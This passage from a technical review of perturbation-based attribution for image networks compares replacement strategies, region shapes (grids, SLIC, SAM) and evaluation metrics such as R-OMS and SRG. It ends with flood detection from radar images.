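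Their remedy is to make the replacement hard to detect. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise. They measured how well different versions of the test agree on the ranking of the eight attribution methods, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

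| Versions compared | Average colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| MIF and LIF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MIF and LIF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MIF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LIF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

One variant of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four in the MIF order and first in the LIF order when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, but first in both orders when they were filled with the neighbour average. Retraining makes little difference with the neighbour average, so Rong and colleagues recommend leaving it out, which cuts the time for one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. They call this procedure ROAD (Remove and Debias).

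Better agreement between the two tests is a good sign, although both could still be wrong. Averaging neighbours also suits scattered pixels better than large regions, because across a 64-pixel square it would produce a smooth blotch that a network could easily tell from a real photograph.

### Holes in the shape of an object

A network can use the outline of a removed object without retraining if it has already learned that shape. For example, sunglasses blacked out on a face still look a lot like black sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed whole objects along their outlines and tested whether a ResNet-50 still predicted the right class.

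A classifier that correctly identifies a masked object might be using the rest of the photograph rather than the mask's outline. To test this, a second version of each mask is cut into four quarters, and each quarter is moved to the opposite corner. This broken mask has the same area and colour, but its outline no longer resembles the object. It also leaves parts of the object in view, so accuracy should be much higher than with the intact mask. If the gap is small, the intact mask's outline is probably helping the classifier.

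For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey holes than with layer masking, which keeps the hole out of the network's calculations. Both objects have a distinctive shape and are often close to the replacement colour. For T-shirts, the gap could be negative. An investigator who blacked out the sunglasses would see little change and wrongly conclude that the network relies on the face.

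The colour can also have the opposite effect. With a black hole in place of a prairie grouse, the network often output "black grouse", a related bird, and it mistook bee-eaters for kites or vultures. The remaining evidence then seems less useful than it is. (Replacement values can resemble a class in radar images too.)

The test isn't perfectly controlled, because breaking the mask changes both the outline and how much of the object is visible. Comparing results across replacement techniques partly makes up for this. The test still gives reason for caution about SAM and other methods whose regions follow whole objects, since their holes have the most informative outlines. A square hole reveals less about the object, although Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a network might associate a rectangle with a class such as "crate".

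### Layer masking

Layer masking tries to give convolutional networks what token dropping gives transformers. At each layer that looks at a small neighbourhood, it does the following:

1. Set the hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill a strip along the inside of the hole with averages of the visible neighbours, so that there is no sharp edge. The strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
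4. Update the mask. A position in the output counts as visible if its filter covered at least one visible position.

Near the end, the network averages each feature map over the image. Layer masking rescales this average so that the hidden area doesn't lower it. With these changes, a ResNet-50 kept its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet above 70% when up to half of the 16 by 16 squares were missing.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also removed regions of three kinds in random order, with about 200 regions per photograph. These figures are the average accuracy from an intact image to a fully masked one, a measure similar to the R-OMS score, which uses confidence instead:

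| Regions | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| 16 by 16 squares | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |

When the removed regions are filled with black or grey, squares disturb the network far more than superpixels do. With layer masking, squares do slightly better than superpixels. Squares therefore harm this network mainly because of how the holes look. Blacking out random squares hurt accuracy more than blacking out the most relevant squares first (0.181 against 0.340), because relevant squares tend to lie together and look less like a maze.

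Layer masking also improved LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 top-ranked regions from 512 photographs, filled them with grey and measured the remaining accuracy, which should be low if the ranking is good. With square regions, accuracy was 0.701 when LIME had used black, 0.609 with grey and 0.334 with layer masking. The test's grey filling should favour the maps made with grey, so the lower figure for layer masking is convincing.

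These results are for a ResNet-50 with plain training. Many later training recipes include images with grey patches, which changes the results. With such a recipe, the same architecture averaged 0.651 with black squares, 0.723 with grey ones and 0.605 with layer masking, so grey was now the best choice. Training can thus matter more than architecture, and the flatworm result of 2022 doesn't necessarily apply to a newer network. However, this training did not fully eliminate mask leakage. For sunglasses and megaliths, the accuracy gap was still smaller with black or grey than with layer masking.

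Layer masking requires changing the network's internal calculations, so it is no use for a model that provides only outputs.

### Filling the hole with generated content

A generative model can fill a hole with content that matches its surroundings, leaving no flat colour or obvious outline. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of filling to search for the parts of an image that would most change the classifier's decision if it had not seen them. In one example, the resulting map for a photograph of a tench, a fish, also marked the net around it, which an earlier method had missed.

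Agarwal and Nguyen added a generative model to three existing methods: the sliding square, LIME and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask. They tested the maps by deletion on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had recognised. A random map scored 0.208, and lower is better:

| Method | Usual replacement | Generated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.200 | 0.177 |
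| LIME | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Learned mask | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The deletion test used a constant colour, so it did not favour the generated content. LIME's maps also became more consistent across random samples, with their rank correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.38 at 150 superpixels. Chang and colleagues' method scored 0.164, better than the plain sliding square but worse than plain LIME. This comparison gives only limited support for their claim that the method produces more compact and relevant maps than earlier ones.

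In another experiment, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, following its outline. A classifier that recognised 92.3% of the intact photographs recognised 26.4% when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they made it grey and 8.9% when the generative model filled the hole. They conclude that generated content removes the evidence more effectively than blur or grey. Random noise lowered the figure to 4.4% although it left the bird's outline visible, so low accuracy can also mean that the replacement confuses the classifier.

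The main objection to filling a removed region with a generative model is that the model may put the object back. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout is missing. A snout is the most likely content for the hole, so the model may draw one. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the snout gets a low score even if the classifier depends on it. Prediction Difference Analysis has the same weakness with predictable textures. The problem is worst for small regions, because more of the object remains for the model to copy. If a region covers the whole dog, the model is more likely to continue the background.

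The same problem affects images where only the object remains. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept 50 birds and had the model fill in everything else, it added feathers and beaks to the background. Their learned mask avoids this by minimizing the area removed. LIME and Shapley methods can't avoid it completely because they also need images with most of the photograph missing.

Generating content is also slow. The model took 0.2 seconds per 512 by 512 pixel image on a graphics card, so the sliding square's 4,356 positions would take almost 15 minutes, though smaller images should take less.

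### Correcting the output instead of the image

Transformers can show missingness bias too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) covered parts of brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue with black squares and studied how a ViT-B/16 classified them. Hiding irrelevant parts of a brain scan could change the output from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" remained when they did not hide the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be.

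MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, corrects the network's raw class scores without changing the image or the network. If z is the list of scores for an altered image, the corrected list is Wz + b. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for each altered image matches the network's prediction for the intact one. It works best with a separate W and b for each fraction of the image removed. Sridhar and colleagues measured bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on altered and on intact images. MCal often reduced this difference more than retraining the network or making the transformer ignore the hidden squares, which is similar to dropping tokens. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest with MCal also preserved the original prediction better when shown alone.

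MCal needs only the raw scores, so it is far easier to apply than layer masking. But its target is questionable when the removed squares contain the evidence. If they cover the whole tumour, the output should change to "healthy", yet MCal is trained to restore "tumor". Its measure of bias has the same flaw, because hiding real tumours should increase "healthy" predictions. MCal may therefore cancel part of the effect that an attribution map should measure.

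## Squares, SLIC and SAM regions in controlled comparisons

Comparisons such as RISE against LIME change the regions along with several other choices. Two studies from 2024 change one choice at a time. Pihlgren and Främling measured the quality of the maps produced with a grid and with SLIC regions. Blücher and colleagues measured how much randomly removing squares, SLIC regions or SAM regions disturbs the network.

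### A grid against SLIC regions

Pihlgren and Främling explained the top predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They divided each photograph into either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC regions grown from 49 centres. They hid regions by fading them towards ImageNet's average colour.

RISE softens its masks by enlarging a small grid. This is impossible with irregular regions, so the comparison used a Gaussian filter to blur the masks instead. On the grid, where both techniques work, their SRG scores differed by at most 0.3 points out of 100.

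They used five formulas to turn the recorded outputs into a score for each region:

- RISE: the average output when the region is visible.
- Prediction difference (PDA): the output for the intact photograph minus the average output when the region is hidden.
- LIME: the region's coefficient in a linear model, fitted without weights.
- SHAP: the same kind of fit, with weights based on those of Kernel SHAP.
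- CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility): a score based on the highest and lowest outputs instead of averages.

In a region-level map, all pixels in a region share its score. Pihlgren and Främling also made pixel-level maps, in which the score of pixel u is a weighted average:

w(u) = Σ w(s) × M_s(u) / Σ M_s(u)

Here w(s) is the score of region s, and M_s(u) is how strongly hiding region s fades pixel u. A pixel near a border therefore gets part of its score from the region next door. These are the SRG scores, multiplied by 100:

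| Regions and type of map | CIU | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, region level | 11.6 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, pixel level | 14.4 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, region level | 15.7 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, pixel level | 16.8 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

SLIC did better than the grid with every formula. For LIME, the gain was 2.4 points at region level and 1.4 at pixel level. Switching from region-level to pixel-level scores added 1.8 points with the grid but only 0.8 with SLIC, probably because SLIC's borders are already better placed, as Pihlgren and Främling suggest.

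*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2025) states its main conclusion in its title. The preprint's results support this conclusion for grid regions. Leaving out CIU, the best and worst formulas differ by 1.2 points in region-level grid maps, while switching to pixel-level scores adds at least 1.6 points and switching to SLIC adds at least 2.2. With SLIC regions, however, pixel-level scores add at most 0.8 points, slightly less than the 0.9-point difference between the best and worst formulas.

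### The number of runs and the choice of combinations

Each score in the table is an average over several sampling plans, which differ in how many altered images they use and which regions they hide. The plans matter far more than the regions:

| Plan | Runs | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of the regions hidden | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Random half of the regions hidden | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
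| Random half of the regions hidden | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Very few regions hidden or very few visible | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| Very few regions hidden or very few visible | 400 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| One region hidden at a time | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region visible at a time | 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

With random sampling, LIME's score rises from 6.8 at 50 runs to 24.1 at 400 and 25.8 at the highest number of runs (8,000 for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for the other two networks). The last step takes at least ten times as many runs and adds only 1.7 points, less than LIME gained from SLIC at region level.

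LIME does badly with 50 runs because it has to estimate 50 numbers, a coefficient for each region plus a constant. It can match all 50 outputs exactly, but any non-additive effect then distorts the coefficients. RISE and PDA only take averages, so they are less fragile.

The table also shows why CIU seemed to do worst in the first comparison. Pihlgren and Främling used it only with the last two plans, where all five formulas score the same. Its average therefore leaves out the random plans with many runs, which raise the other formulas' averages.

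The plan that hides very few regions or leaves very few visible resembles Kernel SHAP, which gives such images the most weight. Even with 8,000 runs, every image in this plan has at most three hidden or at most three visible regions. The SHAP formula did better with random sampling (24.0) than with this plan (18.8). This result is weak evidence about Shapley values, because the preprint's formula differs from Kernel SHAP. It multiplies the outputs and the inputs by the weights but leaves the constant unweighted.

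In a separate experiment with 25 regions, Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values had the highest SRG, at 0.47. Removing one region at a time scored 0.33 and keeping one at a time scored 0.25. Pihlgren and Främling found the opposite order, with 13.3 for removing one region and 14.9 for keeping one, so neither simple rule is reliably better. In both studies, testing regions in many different combinations gave the best maps.

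Pihlgren and Främling report the 2.4-point gain from SLIC only as an average over good and bad plans, so the gain with thousands of random runs could be larger or smaller.

### Why three formulas rank regions identically

PDA and RISE have exactly the same scores at every size of random sample. Some algebra shows why. Suppose that the classifier is additive, so that its output is

f = b + Σ c(j) × z(j)

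where z(j) is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, c(j) is its contribution and b is a constant. Each region is visible with probability p, independently of the others. The average output over all altered images is then μ = b + p × Σ c(j).

On average, region i contributes p × c(i). In the images where it is visible, it contributes c(i), so the average output there is higher than μ by (1 − p) × c(i). In the images where it is hidden, it contributes nothing, and the average output is lower than μ by p × c(i). Writing f(N) for the output of the intact photograph, the scores after many runs are:

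- RISE: μ + (1 − p) × c(i)
- PDA: f(N) − μ + p × c(i)
- LIME: c(i)

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, derive the same formula for RISE with single pixels and p = 0.5. For example, take b = 0.1, p = 0.5 and three regions that contribute 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. Then f(N) = 0.6 and μ = 0.35:

| Contribution | RISE | PDA | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
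| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.1 |

The numbers differ, but every score rises with the contribution, so the order is always the same. SRG depends only on the order.

The agreement doesn't require an additive classifier. For any classifier, let V(i) be the average output with region i visible and H(i) the average with it hidden. Since μ = p × V(i) + (1 − p) × H(i), a region with a higher V(i) must have a lower H(i). RISE uses V(i), PDA uses f(N) − H(i), and LIME's unweighted coefficient approaches V(i) − H(i), so all three put the regions in the same order. If the classifier isn't additive, they can also share errors, such as low scores for a feature that the grid cuts into several pieces.

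With a limited number of runs, LIME can differ from RISE and PDA because it accounts for which other regions were visible in each run. For an additive classifier, a few hundred random images would be enough for LIME to recover the exact contributions, while the averages in RISE and PDA would still contain noise. LIME's lead at 400 runs, 24.1 against 22.9, fits this explanation. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly when there are few runs.

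### R-OMS: how much random removal disturbs the network

Blücher and colleagues compared region shapes without judging maps. They removed regions in random order and recorded the network's confidence in the class it had predicted for the intact photograph. The R-OMS score is this confidence averaged over the whole sequence and over many random orders. OMS stands for "out of model scope", meaning that the model can't handle the altered images reliably, and R stands for "reference", because the score refers to the originally predicted class.

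It matters that R-OMS tracks only the original class. If grey squares make a network classify the image as a checkerboard with high confidence, its confidence in its top class rises as the photograph disappears, but R-OMS stays low. R-OMS is also the deletion-test score of a random map, for which MIF and LIF give the same result on average.

Blücher and colleagues used five replacements:

- the average colour of the dataset
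- a colour drawn from the photograph
- content from a random training photograph
- simple inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the hole
- a diffusion model, which generates new content to match the surroundings

One controlled comparison used squares, SLIC with compactness settings of 1 and 0.1, and SAM regions on a standard ResNet-50. If these settings are on the scale of the SLIC distance formula, pixel position has very little weight at either setting, and both produce irregular regions. SAM determines the number of regions itself, so the comparison used photographs with about 75 SAM regions to keep the number similar across shapes.

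In other experiments, they varied the replacement, the number of regions and the network. For each choice, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest R-OMS score when only that choice changed, and then summarised these differences over the other settings:

| Choice | Spread in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of the regions | 0.037 |

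The replacement had about five times as much effect as the shape, but this ratio depends on which options Blücher and colleagues included. For example, the spread for replacement would be smaller without the diffusion model, which consistently had the highest R-OMS.

The effect of shape can also be much larger than 0.037. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's test with grey regions, the gap between SLIC regions and squares was 0.178. They used about 200 regions instead of 75 and measured accuracy instead of confidence, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

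When regions are replaced with flat colours or content from other photographs, a few large regions disturb the network less than many small ones. The opposite is true with inpainting and diffusion, because it is easier to infer what belongs in a small hole from its surroundings.

### Why SAM regions help a flat colour and hurt a diffusion model

Compared with the other shapes, SAM regions raised R-OMS when the replacement was average colour, colours from the photograph or content from other photographs, and lowered it when the replacement was simple inpainting or diffusion. The choice of replacement therefore mattered least with SAM.

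Blücher and colleagues attribute the gain to mask leakage through the object's outline. They argue that the inpainting methods cannot easily fill an object-shaped hole with meaningful content.

Generative models tend to redraw an object from its remaining parts, which could also explain the lower score with diffusion. If a SAM region covers a whole dog, removing it leaves nothing to copy, so the network's confidence in "dog" falls because the evidence is gone, as intended.

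R-OMS can't distinguish these cases. Blücher and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the altered images are reliable, but a replacement that changed nothing would have the highest score. Picard and colleagues therefore measured separately how far a replacement lowers the network's raw class scores and how unfamiliar the altered image is to the network. Replacements that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar, and no existing replacement did well on both measures.

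One result does support the diffusion model. On a vision transformer, its R-OMS score was very close to the score from dropping the hidden regions' tokens, which involves no replacement. The transformer's internal representations of the remaining tokens were also similar under the two methods.

Even with a perfect replacement, R-OMS would depend on how the regions group the evidence. Suppose that the output is 1 while the network can recognise an object and 0 otherwise, and that the replacement itself has no effect. If the object is a single region, random removal reaches it halfway through on average, so R-OMS is 0.5. If squares divide it into k parts, the result depends on what the network needs:

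| Regions covering the object | Any one part is enough | All parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The general formulas are k/(k + 1) and 1/(k + 1). A difference in R-OMS between SAM and squares could therefore come from how the holes look, what the diffusion model fills them with, or how the regions divide the object.

Some replacements can't give a fair comparison of shapes. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested eight ways of colouring superpixels and found that filling each one with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling them all with a single colour. The difference grew with the number of superpixels, because smaller ones are more even in colour. Squares often contain several colours, so this filling would change them more than it changes superpixels. Neither of the two controlled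 studies used this method.

### How the two studies fit together

Region shape has the smallest effect in one study but matters more than the scoring formula in the other. These results are compatible because the studies use different measures. SRG depends on how well a map ranks pixels, while R-OMS uses no map and depends on how the network responds when regions are removed in random order.

An additive classifier shows that shape can affect one without affecting the other. Suppose that the output falls from 1 to 0 as the evidence disappears, that the replacement has no effect of its own, and that all the evidence is spread evenly over an object the size of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid. In a random order, each region is present for half of the steps on average, so R-OMS is 0.5 for every possible division of the image. SRG depends on where the borders are:

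| Position of the borders | R-OMS | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| One region fits the object exactly | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| The object lies across two cells | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| The object lies across four cells | 0.5 | 0.92 |

If the highest-scoring regions cover a share A of the image, and the test removes their pixels in very small steps and random order, SRG is 1 − A. When cells contain a lot of background, part of the test removes pixels that don't matter. SLIC can improve a map by including less background in its cells, without making random removal disrupt the classifier any less.

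The studies also compare the effect of shape with the effects of different choices. Pihlgren and Främling compared it with the effect of the scoring formula, but most of their formulas must agree given enough random runs, and they didn't vary the replacement. Blücher and colleagues compared it with the effect of the replacement, which mattered most in their experiments. They conclude that using SAM to get more reliable altered images is generally not worth the extra computation. They didn't compare maps made with different shapes, so we don't know from their work whether SAM leads to better maps.

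### The evidence for SRG

The advantage of SLIC depends on SRG, so SRG itself needs testing. Blücher and colleagues used 40 versions of the deletion test to rank six methods that score single pixels using the network's internals, along with a random map, on 100 ImageNet photographs. Across the 40 versions, MIF produced 17 different rankings, LIF produced 23 and SRG produced only 7. With MIF or LIF, anyone who wanted to promote a particular method could look for a version that favoured it.

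The disagreement was serious for Integrated Gradients. When content from training photographs filled the holes, it ranked first among three well-known methods in the MIF order and last in the LIF order. When the diffusion model filled them, it ranked last in MIF and first in LIF. The remaining disagreements under SRG involved only methods next to each other near the bottom of the ranking.

The random baseline causes this by limiting a perfect map's improvement to R-OMS in the MIF order and to 1 − R-OMS in the LIF order. In the experiments, the gaps between methods grew with R-OMS in the MIF order (correlation 0.88) and shrank in the LIF order (correlation −0.92). SRG adds the two improvements, so its theoretical maximum is always 1. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of SRG over the 40 versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for the MIF improvement and 0.0128 for the LIF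 improvement.

(One equation in the preprint labels a higher MIF area and a lower LIF area as better. The paper's diagram and results use the opposite and correct reading.)

Blücher and colleagues repeat in the abstract of the journal version that SRG resolves the disagreement for 40 different strategies. These strategies combine four region counts, five replacements and two networks. The experiment didn't vary the shape of the removed regions, so it doesn't test whether SRG ranks methods consistently across shapes.

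Picard and colleagues also tested SRG with more methods and a wider choice of replacements, and found its rankings not entirely stable. They had ranked more than 15 methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, and the order depended heavily on the replacement. Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. The insertion test therefore mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image resemble the training images again.

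SRG also doesn't cancel every effect of the replacement. Subtracting MIF from LIF removes an effect that adds the same amount to both curves, but not one that reduces the output proportionally. For an additive classifier and a perfect map of an object that covers 20% of the image, SRG is 0.8 if the holes have no effect of their own. If their appearance multiplies the output by a factor that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the holes grow, SRG drops to 0.4, although the map and the evidence are the same. SRG can therefore compare maps tested with the same kind of hole, but it is less reliable when the kinds differ.

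### Does the deletion test favour some shapes?

Pihlgren and Främling's test removes pixels in the order of their scores, so the holes are made of squares for a region-level grid map and of SLIC regions for a SLIC map. They filled the holes with the photograph's average colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that grey squares disturbed a ResNet-50 more than grey SLIC regions did. If the same happened here, the grid maps would have a lower SRG even if they ranked the evidence equally well. Pixel-level maps produce rounder holes, which could also account for part of their gain.

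Ties between pixels in the same region are a smaller problem. The test uses ten images, from intact to fully replaced, so each step replaces 11.1% of the pixels, or about 5.4 grid cells. Each intermediate image therefore has one partly replaced cell, and an arbitrary order decides which of that cell's pixels are replaced first. This affects at most one cell, or 2% of the photograph, at any step, and SLIC regions of similar size have the same problem. Pixel-level scores remove most ties, but they also change the order across regions, because a pixel beside a high-scoring region can rank above pixels in the middle of a weaker region.

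The size of the steps matters more. An object the size of one grid cell disappears in the first MIF step, whether its evidence lies in one region, two cells or four. The divisions that scored 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 with very small steps all score 0.8 in a ten-step test. SLIC's measured advantage must therefore come from larger areas of evidence, a better ranking of the regions or the holes themselves, and not from tighter borders around very small features. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* describes the same problem in very large images, where the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the area, and uses logarithmic steps to detect it.

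Another advantage goes to maps made with the same replacement as the test. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with four replacements and tested each map with all four. The table shows how much SRG the map lost, in thousandths, compared with the map whose replacement matched the test:

| Replacement in the test | Map: average colour | Map: training photographs | Map: colour from the photograph | Map: simple inpainting |
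|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 43.5 |
| Training photographs | 65.2 | 0 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| Colour from the photograph | 6.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 35.8 |
| Simple inpainting | 70.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 0 |

The matching map came first in three of the four tests and lost by 0.0015 in the other. A mismatch could lower the score by as much as 0.072, three times LIME's gain of 0.024 from using SLIC instead of the grid. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values with a mismatched replacement still scored 0.40, above the 0.35 of layer-wise relevance propagation. That is a fair defence of their ranking, but many comparisons between methods depend on smaller differences.

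A linear classifier shows why a map has an advantage when the test uses the same replacement. Replacing a pixel of value x and weight w with a value r lowers the output by w × (x − r). Suppose one pixel has x = 0.5 and w = 1, and another has x = 0.9 and w = 0.5. Replacing them with black (r = 0) gives drops of 0.50 and 0.45, so the first pixel ranks higher. Mid-grey (r = 0.5) gives drops of 0 and 0.20, so the second ranks higher. Each order is the best possible for a test that uses the same replacement. Picard and colleagues prove that with a zero replacement, occlusion and RISE give the best possible deletion score on a linear model. This advantage should not affect the comparison of the grid with SLIC much, because Pihlgren and Främling used similar flat colours for the maps and the test, and the same ones for both shapes.

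The map and the test that evaluates it can use the same region shape as well as the same replacement. If a network reacts to the straight edges of grey squares, the squares that cause the strongest reaction get high scores in the map, and removing them first in the test causes the same reaction. The map then does well partly because it predicts the network's response to grey squares.

Maps with scattered scores can also gain an advantage in the MIF order. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that the output in a deletion test falls both because the removed pixels carried information and because the remaining pixels become isolated, which makes the image unlike anything the network was trained on. Deleting scattered pixels therefore lowers the output faster than deleting a compact region, even if the scattered pixels are no more important. In the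 LIF order, this faster drop is a disadvantage, so SRG should offset some of the error.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) treats mask leakage as a known weakness of deletion tests and adds the ROAD test of Rong and colleagues as a check. With SAM regions, removing the object first leaves a hole with its outline, and removing it last leaves a neat cut-out on a plain background. Either can keep the output high, which makes the map look worse in the first case and better in the second. These two errors would probably partly cancel in SRG, but they cancel completely only if they are equally large.

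Separating a map's quality from the effect of the shape of the regions removed to test it would require a crossed experiment. The experiment would average the pixel scores of both the grid map and the SLIC map within grid cells, run the deletion test by removing whole cells, and then repeat the process with SLIC regions. If the SLIC map did better both times, its advantage would come from its borders or its ranking. If each map did better only with its own kind of region, the 2.4-point difference would come mostly from the test.

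## Squares and superpixels in flood detection from radar

Neither of the two controlled studies on photographs compared maps across both region shapes and replacements. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) vary both in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, but they use radar images of floods. Their network labels each pixel as water or background instead of classifying the whole image, and a flat patch inserted into a radar image can look like either.

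### A label for every pixel

A radar satellite can observe the ground through cloud by sending down radio pulses and recording the echoes. Smooth water reflects the pulses away from the satellite and looks dark, while land usually looks brighter. But brightness doesn't always distinguish water from land. Mountain shadows are also dark, and Bonafilia, Tellman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sen1Floods11* that flooded vegetation and flooded towns can look brighter than they did before the flood.

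Schlegel and Hänsch used about 450 hand-labelled images from Bonafilia and colleagues' collection, which covers 11 floods. Each image is 512 by 512 pixels, or about 5 km wide, since a pixel covers 10 metres on the ground. Each image has two brightness channels, VV and VH, for two orientations of the returning radio waves. The network is a standard U-Net, which analyses an image at several scales and outputs a probability of water for each pixel.

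Researchers call this task semantic segmentation. According to *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024), others had already extended occlusion, SHAP and RISE to it. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) introduced a search for the parts of a chosen object's surroundings that a network needs to label that object. The search can return no regions if the network needs none of the surroundings.

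### Scoring a region by its effect elsewhere

A segmentation network has one output per pixel, so the method needs a rule for combining 262,144 changes into a single score. Schlegel and Hänsch first choose the pixels whose labels they want to explain, usually all those that the network labels as water in the intact image. They call these pixels the attribution area. They then replace one region, run the network again and compute

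r(i) = (1/N(i)) × Σ [p(u, intact image) − p(u, image with region i replaced)]

where p is the probability of water at pixel u. The sum covers the N(i) pixels of the attribution area that lie outside region i. A positive score means that the replacement made the network less sure of the water elsewhere, so the region counts as supporting evidence. A negative score means that the network became more sure, and Schlegel and Hänsch call such a region disturbing.

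The average change in probability leaves out the altered region because the probabilities change most there. Suppose the network labels 1,000 pixels as water and a square covers 200 of them. If the square now looks like land, the probability of water might fall by 0.7 at those 200 pixels and by 0.01 at the other 800. The average over all 1,000 pixels would be 0.148, nearly all of it from inside the square, where the network has simply recognised the new content. The average over the 800 pixels outside the square would be 0.01.

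The score therefore measures how much a region helps the network label pixels outside that region. If a network labelled each pixel using only that pixel's brightness, every region would score zero, and the scores would not show that the network relied on brightness.

The score also depends on how much water the image contains. A region that lowers the probability by 0.2 at 500 nearby water pixels scores 0.1 if N(i) is 1,000 and 0.001 if N(i) is 100,000. This probably explains part of why Schlegel and Hänsch found low scores in images that are nearly all water and high scores in images with very little water.

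### The regions and the replacements

The squares had sides of 8, 32 or 128 pixels, placed either edge to edge or with a stride of half their width. If no square extends beyond the image, the numbers of squares are:

| Side of the square | Width on the ground | Edge to edge | Half overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 80 m | 4,096 | 16,129 |
| 32 pixels | 320 m | 256 | 961 |
| 128 pixels | 1,280 m | 16 | 49 |

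Each square takes at least one run of the network. Schlegel and Hänsch also divided the images into SLIC regions of about the same sizes as the squares. They assigned each square's score to its centre and interpolated between the centres, but gave every pixel of a SLIC region the same score.

They used five replacements:

- the lowest value in each channel
- the mean value of the background
- a single random value, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the region's surroundings
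- a patch from another image
- the region's own pixels in random order

The last three involve chance, so Schlegel and Hänsch repeated them several times and averaged the maps.

### Larger regions, larger scores

The comparison of regions kept the background mean as the replacement. Squares and SLIC regions of similar size scored in the same range, but larger regions scored higher than smaller ones because they removed more of the image.

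*On Perturbation-Based XAI for Flood Detection from SAR Images* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also uses *Sen1Floods11* images and gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. For one image, with the overall mean as the replacement, the colour scale of the map runs to ±0.010 for 128-pixel squares, ±0.003 for 32-pixel squares and ±0.0004 for 8-pixel squares. The largest square has 256 times the area of the smallest, but its scale is only 25 times as wide. One likely reason is that a large square contains areas whose opposite effects partly cancel. Another is that most of a large square has less influence than the strongest 8-pixel squares, which are the most influential spots in the image.

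A score of 0.003 is near the top of the scale for one size of square but unremarkable for another, so scores from maps with different region sizes can't be compared directly.

Large squares also mix water with land. A river 100 metres wide is 10 pixels across, so if it runs straight through a square, it fills 8% of a 128-pixel square and 31% of a 32-pixel one. Each square has only one score, which doesn't show whether the river or its banks caused the change. An 8-pixel square fits inside the river, but its effect is small and the full map takes thousands of runs. Overlapping squares made the maps less fragmented, but each square still mixed water with land.

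SLIC regions followed the banks. Schlegel and Hänsch found that these regions mixed the two classes less, especially when their size suited the features in the image, and that maps made with them matched the structures in the image best.

The match between the map and the banks is weak evidence about the network. Every pixel in a SLIC region gets the same score, so the map would follow the banks even if the scores were random. The match looks particularly good in flood images because SLIC groups pixels by brightness, and water differs from land mainly in brightness.

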